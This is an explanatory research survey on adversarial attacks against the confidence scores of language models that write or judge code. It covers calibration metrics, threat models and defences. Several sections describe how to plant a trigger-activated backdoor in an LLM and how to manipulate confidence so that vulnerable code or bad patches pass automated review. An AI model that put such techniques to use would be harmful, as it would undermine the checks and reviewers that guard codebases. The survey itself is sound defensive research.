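# Adversarial resilience of uncertainty estimates in language models used for software engineering

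## What uncertainty estimates for code are, and what it means to attack them

An uncertainty estimate is a number attached to a machine-learning model's output that indicates how likely the output is to be wrong. Confidence is the same signal expressed as how likely the output is to be right. In software engineering, the output is code or a judgement about code. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text, may complete a line in an editor, write a function from a description, propose a patch for a bug, or label a function as vulnerable or safe. The adversarial resilience of an uncertainty estimate is the degree to which it stays informative when someone has a motive and the means to distort it.

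Confidence estimates matter because tools can act on them. Running tests gives better evidence, but tests are often missing or incomplete, while a confidence estimate comes with the output and takes little extra computation. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, describe a policy a development team might adopt: accept high-confidence code after a light review, read medium-confidence code with care, and reject the rest. Their results also give a reason to be wary of this policy, since line completions with an average probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time.

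Some papers distinguish uncertainty from confidence more strictly. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty as a property of the question (how widely the possible answers spread) and confidence as a property of one answer. The distinction rarely matters here, because a tool evaluating one patch needs a score for that patch.

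### Four families of signal

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation uses probabilities the model already produces while generating code. A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of either) at a time and computes a probability for each token given everything before it. Averaging these probabilities over the output gives one confidence score. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence, which shrinks as the code gets longer. Both scores suit code poorly because a single token can decide whether a program works. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) shows a function by GPT-4o whose only error is one comparison sign. Even a very low probability for that sign would barely change the average over the whole function. For this reason, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration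 of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests the minimum, which is the probability of the least likely token. The minimum ranked correct bug fixes above incorrect ones better than the averages did across 14 open models, but the averages ranked better on edits that human code reviewers had asked for. This is probably because several different edits can satisfy a reviewer, so a low-probability token doesn't necessarily mark an error.

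A tool can also ask the model how confident it is. The model may write a number in its answer, which is called verbal confidence, or it may answer "True" or "False" when asked whether the code is correct, with the probability of the token "True" used as the score. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended this to coding agents, which read files and issue commands over many steps. A reviewing agent received the task description and a finished patch, explored the repository, and estimated the probability that the patch solved the task. Such a score depends on whatever text the model has just read, including text that strangers wrote.

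A tool can estimate uncertainty without access to the model's probabilities by drawing several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they disagree. It can compare the answers' text or, as semantic entropy does, their meaning. Gros and Devanbu apply the idea line by line, assigning more confidence to lines that stay the same across most samples than to lines that keep changing. The method requires several generations instead of one. Even without an attack, it misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, because the samples agree.

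The remaining family of estimates uses the network's internal values. At every layer and for every token, a model computes a long vector of numbers called an internal representation, or hidden state (*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, 2025). Researchers collect these vectors for code they know to be right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) contrasted the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs for the same task in four models, and the resulting signal outperformed both token probabilities and verbal confidence. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that some of the signal is present at the last token of the prompt, before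 the model has written any code. The probe can also be applied to a different model from the one that wrote the code. Gros and Devanbu used a small model to flag doubtful lines in code from far larger ones. Hidden states are harder for an outsider to reach than the wording of an answer, but they can be changed. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) points to parallel security research that both reads and steers a "vulnerability direction" in the same space.

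### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches observed frequency: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the outputs into groups of similar confidence (often ten bands of equal width), takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

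ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of outputs in group i, N is the total number of outputs, accᵢ is the share of group i that is correct, and confᵢ is the group's mean confidence. An ECE of zero means that mean confidence equals accuracy in every group. ECE is always at least the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, so a model that averages 73% confidence and is correct 35% of the time has an ECE of at least 0.38.

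Ranking correct outputs above wrong ones is a separate property, usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an expected value of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Good calibration does not imply good ranking of correct solutions above wrong ones, or vice versa. Spiess and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5 on a set of beginners' programming problems, where about 72% of its solutions pass. If every solution gets a confidence of 72%, ECE is zero, but the score cannot distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. If every correct solution instead gets 99% and every wrong one 98%, the ranking is perfect, but ECE is about 0.27.

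This happens with real systems too. Platt scaling, a standard repair for poor calibration, fits a logistic curve from raw score to observed success, using outputs whose correctness is known. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the confidence that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, gave for finished patches. ECE dropped from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUC stayed at 0.58 because the curve rescales the scores without reordering them. Despite the low ECE, the scores still barely separated correct patches from incorrect ones.

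For this reason, many studies also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They convert it into a skill score, the fraction by which the estimate improves on always quoting the base rate (the overall share of correct outputs). A skill score of zero means the estimate does no better than the base rate, and a negative score means it does worse.

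In selective prediction, a tool accepts outputs whose confidence passes a threshold and sends the rest elsewhere, usually to a person. Coverage is the share of all outputs that the tool accepts. Accepted-set error is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so it describes the code that ends up in the codebase. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers accepted-set error only if the score tends to rank correct outputs above wrong ones.

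### How good the signals are when nobody interferes

Any claim about an attack needs a baseline, and uncertainty estimates for code are poor even without an attack. In a study that first appeared in 2024 and then at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025, Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on writing functions, completing lines and repairing single-line bugs. For the scores built from token probabilities, ECE ran from 0.09 to 0.73. The highest ECE was for GPT-3.5's average token probability on real bugs, about a fifth of which the model fixed. Asking the model "True or False?" about its repairs produced an ECE between 0.02 and 0.07, but skill scores of only −0.01 to 0.05. Confidence estimates that stay near the base rate would produce this pattern.

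Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real repositories. When reviewing finished patches, the GPT agent predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude 61% against 27%. ECE was 0.42, 0.66 and 0.37 respectively, no better than much of what Spiess and colleagues found with far weaker models, though on far harder tasks. AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58, and with only 100 tasks, the interval around GPT's 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance performance. The models tended to be overconfident: across all models and methods, 62% of predictions on failing tasks were at 0.7 or above, while only 11% of those on successful tasks were below 0.3. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs lowered ECE for all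 three models, to 0.30 for GPT and 0.24 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues call this "adversarial" prompting because the reviewer is sceptical, but it does not involve an attacker.

The most recent measurement for token probabilities comes from *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026). The study tested four open code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 17 scores computed during or after generation, most of them from token probabilities or from agreement among up to ten samples. On two sets of short programming problems, no score reached an AUC above 0.70, and the best score varied by model and benchmark. The study also tested the accept-or-defer rule directly. On one of those sets, MBPP+, CodeLlama was right 46.0% of the time overall and 65.8% of the time on the tenth of its programs with the highest confidence, but OpenCoder's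 accuracy barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.1%. On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark with many library calls, none of the most confident tenth of programs from either CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder passed. A tool with that threshold would have had an accepted-set error of 100% even without an attack.

The models in that study are small, so the results may not carry over to the systems that firms deploy. This is difficult to check because some vendors of closed models block access to token probabilities. There is some progress on automated repair. When Lin and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the average token probability, five of their 14 models had practically the same confidence for every bug fix. When they used the minimum token probability instead, the rescaled scores of all 14 spread over at least five of the ten bands, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.07. Nearly all of this work defines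 "correct" as passing tests, satisfying an analysis tool or matching a reference solution. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) observes that most earlier studies leave out whether the code is secure, which is the property an attacker would care about most.

An ECE of 0.4 after an attack is little evidence of harm by itself, since some agents have an ECE that high before the attack. The attack's effect is better judged by the change from the undisturbed state, in a measure that the tool depends on.

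### An attack in numbers

Suppose a tool handles 100 patches, of which 70 are correct. It accepts the 50 that meet its threshold, and 3 of these are wrong. Coverage is 50% and accepted-set error is 6%. The other 50, of which 23 are correct, go to a person.

An attacker now raises the confidence of 10 more wrong patches above the threshold without changing the patches themselves. The tool accepts 60 patches, of which 13 are wrong, and accepted-set error rises to 21.7%. A second attacker instead pushes the confidence of 20 correct patches below the threshold. The tool then accepts 30, of which 3 are wrong. Coverage falls to 30% and accepted-set error rises to 10%, even though the tool accepts no additional wrong patches. Reviewers receive 70 patches instead of 50.

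To apply the standard measures to this case, we assume that every accepted patch has a confidence of 94% and every deferred patch 46%, which is perfectly calibrated before the attack.

| | No attack | 10 wrong patches raised | 20 correct patches lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Coverage | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong patches accepted | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Accepted-set error | 6% | 21.7% | 10% |
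| ECE | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Neither attack changes accuracy, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not detect either one. Both attacks change ECE and AUC, but by similar amounts, so these metrics don't distinguish an attack that lets ten bad patches into the codebase from one that wastes reviewers' time. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, which removes the gap's direction. Coverage and accepted-set error together show which attack occurred.

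### Who could attack, and what counts as an attack

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For tools that work on code, three positions matter most.

Someone who submits code controls the input to a detector or reviewing model. They can rename variables, add comments or insert statements that never run. Many of these edits are semantics-preserving, meaning that they don't change what the program does, so a vulnerability remains after them. An attacker would naturally make such edits to get bad code accepted without human review. The attacker usually can't see the model's internals, but may see the tool's verdict and be able to resubmit.

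An attacker can also act before the code exists, by writing an issue or a prompt. Anyone can file a bug report in a public project, and an agent that repairs bugs will read it. The report can influence the patch, the confidence the agent states in it, or both.

The supplier of a model or of training data has the deepest access. This attacker can plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the backdoor could produce high confidence on code with a certain marker. Calibration data provide a similar but more limited way to manipulate confidence. Platt scaling needs examples whose correctness is known, and Spiess and colleagues found that it can take more than 64 of them before rescaling helps. They suggest that a tool could collect these labels by logging which completions users accept or which pass their tests. If outsiders can contribute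 to such a log, they can distort the curve that Platt scaling fits to it.

An overconfidence attack makes a model look more certain than its accuracy warrants, as with the 10 wrong patches above, and an underconfidence attack makes it look less certain, as with the 20 correct ones. An attack is adaptive if the attacker optimises it against the specific signal or defence in use. A signal that has been tested only against attacks designed for something else has not yet been tested rigorously.

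An ordinary attack on accuracy targets the model's answers. Suppose the attacker makes the model get 10 of the 47 correct accepted patches wrong. If confidence stays where it was, the tool still accepts 50 patches, of which 13 are wrong, an accepted-set error of 26%. If confidence in those 10 patches falls below the threshold, the tool accepts 40, of which 3 are wrong, an error of 7.5%. The attack causes the same number of wrong answers in both cases, but in the second the uncertainty estimate keeps the 10 new errors from being accepted. Most robustness studies of code models have traditionally counted how often an attack flips the answer, and that count alone does not distinguish the two cases.

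Distribution shift, meaning any difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it is used on, can do similar damage without an attacker. Spiess and colleagues fitted a Platt scaling curve to line completion, then applied it to function writing. Average ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54, and the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28. Moving the curve between two sets of function-writing problems did almost no harm. Lin and colleagues report a gap whose cause is less clear. To keep models from reciting memorised answers, they had another model rename identifiers and reorder statements in their code-review examples, and they took the calibration curve from a different collection of reviews. With minimum token probability as the score and an exact match with the reference counted as correct, CodeLlama-70B had an ECE of 0.04 on bug fixes and 0.21 on these reviews. The two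 results differ in task, source of calibration data and wording of the code, so the renaming may account for much of the gap or none of it.

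## Attacks that change a model's confidence and can leave its answer alone

Much of the early research into direct attacks on uncertainty estimates concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones without changing any predicted class, so accuracy stays the same while accepted-set error rises. The paper gives the example of a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wanted to ruin the lender would raise the model's confidence in its wrong predictions of repayment.

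In the simplest version, the confidence estimate is the softmax score, the probability that the network assigns to the class it has chosen. The attacker computes the gradient of this score to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase it. The attacker then changes every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises confidence if the prediction is wrong and lowers it if the prediction is correct. If this changes the predicted class, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every attempt changes the class.

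An attack on confidence alone can use smaller steps than an attack on accuracy because it doesn't have to move the image across the boundary between two classes. It only has to change the model's confidence in that image relative to others. The confidence ranking gets somewhat worse as soon as one wrong prediction ranks above one correct one.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested a white-box attacker, who has the network and can compute exact gradients, and a black-box attacker, who sees only the predicted classes and computes gradients on substitute networks. Both need to know which predictions are wrong, which makes large-scale attacks harder. An attacker could get the correct labels from another accurate model, or might do without them and raise confidence in one class that suits the attacker, such as "approve the loan".

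### How far the estimates moved

The main experiments used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The main measure is accepted-set error averaged over all levels of coverage. If confidence ranks predictions at random, this average equals e, the model's overall error rate. If every wrong prediction ranks above every correct one, the accepted set is entirely wrong until coverage reaches e, and at any higher coverage c its error is e/c. The average is then e · (1 + ln(1/e)). For EfficientNetB0, which misclassifies 22.3% of the images, the average rises from 22.3% under random ranking to 55.8% under the worst possible ranking.

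Among the other estimates, a deep ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and computes the uncertainty from the averaged output. The table gives the average accepted-set error under the white-box attack, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column follows from each model's error rate.

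| Confidence estimate | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ResNet50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24.0% |
| Softmax, EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Softmax, MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 28.2% |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet50s | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% | 22.4% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Dropout, MobileNetV2, 30 runs | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% | 28.3% |

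At ε = 0.005, EfficientNetB0's confidence ranking was within one percentage point of the worst possible. An operator who accepted only its most confident 20% of predictions would have received almost nothing but errors. The ensembles still ranked predictions better than chance at ε = 0.0005, when the single networks no longer did, but they had lost most of that advantage at ε = 0.005.

The dropout figures come from an attack on the softmax score of one ordinary run. When Galil and El-Yaniv instead attacked the dropout-based uncertainty at ε = 0.005, the average error for MobileNetV2 was slightly lower than under the softmax attack, at 58.8%. They suspect that attacking the softmax score affects the distance to the class boundary more directly. An attacker may therefore not need to know which estimate a tool uses, and a test that attacks only that estimate can understate the risk.

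They found the same pattern with SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns which predictions to reject. With one version trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the operator accepts 64.8% of the images, and 0.12% of those are wrong. The attack through the softmax score raised the error rate among accepted images to 7.96%, which means the operator would accept nearly all of the model's mistakes. The model gets 5.17% of all images wrong, so that rate would be 7.98% if every mistake were accepted.

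The black-box attack was weaker and depended on how well the substitutes matched the target. With ten ResNet50 networks as substitutes and ε = 0.005, the average error rose to 43.7% for another ResNet50 but only to 18.5% for EfficientNetB0, which is still better than random ranking. Raising ε to 0.05 increased EfficientNetB0's average error to 30.1%.

The smallest steps also assume an attacker with unusual access, who can write directly to the network's input. An ordinary image file stores each colour in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on this scale, so it can't directly hold a change of 0.0005. It can hold a change of 0.05, which is about 13 levels.

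### The threat model in symbols

Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker has to know the right answers. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, set out a threat model for an attacker who doesn't. This attacker wants to spoil the uncertainty estimate whether or not the prediction is correct, and solves:

minimise γ · U(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

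Here x is the input, δ is the attacker's change to it, ε is the limit on the size of that change, and U is the uncertainty estimate. The experiments measured size as the largest change to any one pixel value. With γ = 1 the attacker looks for the lowest uncertainty within the limit (an overconfidence attack), and with γ = −1 for the highest (an underconfidence attack).

To keep the answer fixed, the attacker adds a condition. If f_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c, and ŷ is the class it chose before the change, the condition is:

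f_ŷ(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for every class c

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack keeps the model's answers the same while raising uncertainty for correct predictions and lowering it for wrong ones. Keeping the answer the same limits how far an attacker can lower confidence. The most likely of K classes always has a probability of at least 1/K, so a model with two labels, such as "vulnerable" and "safe", can't drop below 50% confidence in an unchanged answer. Its confidence can still fall below any acceptance threshold above 50%, and it can rise as high as 100%.

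Ledda, Angioni and colleagues class overconfidence attacks as a threat to a system's integrity, because the system then relies on outputs that need checking. They class underconfidence attacks as a threat to availability. In their medical example, an attacker raises the uncertainty of tumour assessments, so doctors lose time on cases that don't need a second look. Their experiments cover only overconfidence.

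They tested ensembles of five networks, dropout, and DUQ, a method that measures uncertainty as the distance between an input's internal representation and the nearest class centre. For the ensembles and dropout, the most effective attack raised the probability of the class that was already most likely. It lowered uncertainty on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy, so it needed neither the right answers nor an explicit condition on the label. Directly minimising the disagreement among the network's runs was less effective, which fits Galil and El-Yaniv's result for dropout.

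Ledda, Angioni and colleagues tested how this affects a reject option by mixing 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images of classes that the networks had never seen. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images removed the unfamiliar ones first. As the changes to the unfamiliar images grew towards 8/255, or eight colour levels, ensembles and some of the dropout networks began to reject the familiar images first.

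Ledda, Angioni and colleagues found ensembles the least robust method and dropout the most robust, which seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv. But Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network and measured ranking, with changes of at most 0.005 in the white-box case. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, used changes up to six times larger and mainly measured how far the uncertainty fell. Ensembles may well delay the damage from small changes and still fail under larger ones.

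The 2023 paper also explains why uncertainty once looked like a good way to detect attacks on accuracy. Such an attack first raises uncertainty, because the network's runs disagree while the prediction crosses the class boundary. Uncertainty falls only once the wrong class is firmly ahead, so an attacker who stops at the first wrong answer leaves it high. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues recount a defence by Feinman and colleagues that used this effect to catch 96% of altered CIFAR-10 images, with 1% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then adapted their attack to optimise against the uncertainty as well, and got past the defence 98% of the time, though with notably larger changes to the images.

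Other attacks target the calibration of the probabilities. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes four by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo. One raises confidence in all predictions, and another lowers it. A third, the "maximum miscalibration" attack, raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack does. The fourth picks a random confidence target for each input. It does less damage but is harder to notice, because it leaves a more natural spread of confidence scores.

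### A backdoor that creates doubt

All of these attackers alter the input after training, but a model's supplier can build the weakness in beforehand. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contains a trigger, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the options, while its top choice is meant to stay the same.

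The attacker starts from a clean model and needs no knowledge of how its developers trained it. The attacker asks the model to answer every training question and records its answers. Half of the questions then receive the trigger, and the attacker trains the model further on a loss with two parts:

loss = λ · D(uniform ‖ answer probabilities with the trigger) + cross-entropy with the recorded answers

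D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence term pulls the answer probabilities towards uniform when the trigger is present. The cross-entropy term penalises the model for moving away from its recorded answers, and λ sets the balance between the two. With six options, a uniform distribution gives each one a probability of 16.7%, so the chosen answer has to stay slightly more probable than the rest.

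Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B on 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four general datasets, and tested them on a fifth dataset about summarising documents. They tried three triggers: adding a short string before the word "Answer:", changing that word to "The answer is", and rewriting the prompt in Shakespearean style. With the short string, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for the three smaller models and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Most success rates for the other two triggers were also 100%.

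Zeng and colleagues count the trigger as successful if it raises uncertainty at all, so a success rate of 100% shows that the effect is consistent but not that it is large enough to cross a tool's threshold. They measure uncertainty in two ways, as the entropy of the answer probabilities (their spread over the options) and as the size of the set of answers that a statistical method called conformal prediction can't rule out, and they report the lower of the two success rates. They check that the trigger preserves answers by comparing accuracy with and without it, but accuracy can stay similar even if some answers change, as long as gains and losses balance.

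The backdoor also worked under conditions not used in training, though less reliably for Mistral. When Zeng and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the success rate stayed at 100% for three models and fell to 76.8% for Mistral. On biomedical questions with four options instead of six, Mistral's rate fell to 57.2%, while the other models' rates stayed high.

They also used Mistral to test defences, with the short string as the trigger. Training on another 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. A filter that deletes words to which another language model assigns low probability reduced it to 98%. Zeroing the 20% of parameters with the smallest absolute values reduced it to 76.8%. A team that downloads a model with such a backdoor and fine-tunes it on its own clean data might therefore keep the backdoor without knowing it.

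The backdoor creates false doubt, as an underconfidence attack does. False certainty would be more dangerous, since a trigger in a bad patch could get the patch accepted. Zeng and colleagues say the attacker can choose the target distribution, and in principle an attacker could replace the uniform target with one that puts nearly all the probability on the chosen answer. They report no experiment of this kind, and the papers on image classifiers discussed above don't train backdoors.

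### Adversarial training as a defence

The best-known defence against attacks on accuracy is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer looks for the change to the input, within a set limit, that most harms the model's prediction, then trains the model on the changed input. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue that this also protects the uncertainty estimate without special measures.

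Their theory covers a problem with two classes, A and B. Let z be the true probability that an input belongs to class A. With enough data, ordinary training leads the model to predict z. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the predicted probability of the right class by β. If the model predicts α for class A, its average loss under attack is:

−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best prediction:

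α = z − β · (2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model should predict 0.82. Adversarial training therefore moves predictions towards 50% and makes the model underconfident on undisturbed inputs.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues conclude that, with two classes, a model that is hard to push across the class boundary is also hard to push to maximum doubt, because uncertainty peaks at that boundary. They also conclude that an overconfidence attack becomes harder, because it starts from higher uncertainty and has further to go. The first argument is stronger, because the theorem establishes the higher starting point for an overconfidence attack but does not limit how far the attack can move the score from there.

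They measured the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for one input. They tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection. Fifteen were for CIFAR-10, with input changes of up to 8/255, and eight were for ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255. One CIFAR-10 model had a very small span, but they mark its result as unreliable because its design can make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model safe. For the other 14, the mean span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30 for ten classes. For the ImageNet models, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91.

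All 23 classifiers had the defence, so these figures alone don't show how much it helped. In the longer version, published in *Pattern Recognition* (2025), Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues attacked two models for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, one with adversarial training and one without. The mean span was 2.64 for the undefended model, close to the maximum of 3.04, and 0.25 for the model with adversarial training. The two models also have different architectures, so the training may not account for all of the difference.

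A small span doesn't by itself make an estimate useful, since a model that gives every input the same confidence has a span of zero. In a similar case from the results, the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span is correct on 85.7% of undisturbed images, but its average confidence is about 39 percentage points below its accuracy. A tool with a 90% confidence threshold would have to defer nearly half of its outputs or more, even without an attack.

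Underconfidence also affects how to interpret the calibration results. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues report that only a few CIFAR-10 models and half of the ImageNet models became overconfident under an overconfidence attack. Many of the rest started out so underconfident that the attack only brought them closer to good calibration. The shift in confidence is more informative. Excluding the unreliable model, the attack raised average confidence by 7 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 9 to 27 on ImageNet. A team that first corrected the underconfidence, for example with Platt scaling, would lose that margin, and the attack could then make its model overconfident by most of the shift, or by more if the correction stretched the scores.

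The defence also helped only partly with unfamiliar inputs. The researchers mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from classes outside the training set and ran an overconfidence attack on the 800. For one typical model, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.82 to 0.64. For another, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so its predictions now tended to be more confident for the unfamiliar images than for the familiar ones.

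Galil and El-Yaniv had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2021, when they compared the ordinary EfficientNetB0 with an adversarially trained version and saw no significant gain. Their figures are more mixed. In the white-box case at ε = 0.0005, average accepted-set error rose to 29.2% for the ordinary network and only 14.5% for the adversarially trained one. At ε = 0.005, the adversarially trained network no longer had an advantage (55.3% against 57.0%). It came from work that used adversarial examples to improve ordinary image recognition, while RobustBench collects models built to withstand attack. Galil and El-Yaniv also measure ranking, while Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues measure the movement of entropy. Together, the papers support only the claim that strong adversarial training reduces how far an attacker can move the estimate, for the kind and size of change that the developer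 trained against.

The proof behind this claim also assumes two classes, plentiful data and training that reaches its theoretical equilibrium. The experiments measure uncertainty only as the entropy of a single network's output, and leave out estimates based on disagreement between networks. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. A ResNet50 trained this way scored 62.6% on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary ResNet50 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked.

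Obadinma, Zhu and Guo designed two defences specifically for uncertainty estimates, which Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues also describe. One is adversarial training on examples from the maximum miscalibration attack, to prepare the model for that attack. The other, compression scaling, works after training and moves low confidence scores into a higher range. This could help against an attack that lowers confidence, but on its own it can't distinguish low scores caused by the attacker from those that reflect real uncertainty.

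### Guarantees instead of tests

Every result so far depends on particular attacks, and a stronger attack could overturn it. Certification aims for a bound that holds for every change within a stated limit, including changes nobody has thought of. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) seek such a bound for calibration in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*.

A ceiling on the Brier score under attack is simple to compute if a developer can prove that no allowed change alters a model's answer or moves its confidence outside a range from l to u. The largest squared error an attacker can cause is then (1 − l)² for a correct answer and u² for a wrong one, and the ceiling is the average of these values over a test set. With a range from 0.70 to 0.95, a correct answer contributes at most 0.09 and a wrong one at most about 0.90. A ceiling for ECE is harder to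 compute because a change in confidence can also move an output from one group to another, where its error may cancel or add to that of other outputs.

Proving the range is difficult. One established method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the model's answers. This provably limits how much a change to the input can affect the combined result, but only for changes up to a certain size. The model also has to run many times for each input.

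### From pixels to programs

The formal objective carries over to code with one substitution. Instead of all images within a distance ε of x, the attacker searches a set T(x) of programs that behave like x and that a person could plausibly submit:

minimise γ · U(x′) over x′ in T(x)

The same measures apply to code models, where one obstacle for attackers is smaller. Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker must find out which predictions are wrong, which is hard for thousands of images collected by someone else. A person who deliberately submits a vulnerable function already knows that "safe" is the wrong answer and only needs to raise the model's confidence in that one mistake.

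The sizes of the effects on images don't carry over to code. An image attacker can follow the gradient, move every pixel slightly, and halve the step if the answer changes. Edits to program text can't be scaled down this way, because renaming a variable replaces one sequence of tokens with another. Even the smallest available edit may flip the label or leave the confidence unchanged. The gradient can suggest which names to try, but the attacker still has to test actual replacements. If the tool returns only a verdict, the attacker may have to search on a substitute model and hope that the result transfers. For images, transfer worked much better when the substitutes resembled the target.

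The distance between two programs is also a poor guide to whether they behave the same way. Changing `<` to `<=` alters one symbol but can introduce a bug, while consistently renaming every local variable can alter hundreds of tokens without changing behaviour. A limit on the number of changed tokens would therefore allow some edits that break the program and forbid others that are harmless. Researchers who study code instead need a list of permitted transformations, such as the renamings later tried on vulnerability detectors. For less mechanical edits, they also need to check that the program's behaviour hasn't changed.

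This also affects the defences. The proof about adversarial training involves only how far an attacker can move the predicted probability, so its logic could apply to a two-label detector. But the developer would still have to find the most harmful edit at every training step, and the experiments above tested only images. Randomised smoothing usually adds numerical noise to pixels, which has no direct equivalent for variable names. Trying every edit is rarely practical, since a function with five variables and 100 candidate names has about nine billion possible renamings.

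Zeng and colleagues' backdoor needs the least adaptation because its triggers are already text. A comment or an unusual identifier could replace the short string, and a detector that answers "vulnerable" or "safe" with a single token is similar to a model answering a multiple-choice question with two options. Tests are still needed to show whether the attack would work as well on code.

These attacks are harder to apply to code generation. An attacker has to preserve only one label when targeting a classifier, but a generated function may contain hundreds of tokens, and a small change in the prompt can produce a different program. Keeping the same answer could mean keeping the same text or only the same behaviour, and an attacker who aims for the same behaviour has to run or analyse the code to check it. Zeng and colleagues note a related obstacle for their own backdoor method, which is that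 it is unclear how to define the uncertainty it should change in open-ended generation. A confidence score that the model writes in its response avoids that problem, because the attacker has a single number to change and can try to change it through the prompt.

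## Attacks on the confidence a model states in words

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) present what they call the first comprehensive study of attacks on verbal confidence. Earlier attacks on confidence, including Zeng and colleagues' backdoor, changed the model's internal probabilities.

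The experiments use exam and general-knowledge questions, not code. However, one cited application is close to software engineering. It uses verbal confidence to help on-call engineers decide whether to trust GPT-4's explanation of a cloud outage.

### Four ways to ask, three places to interfere

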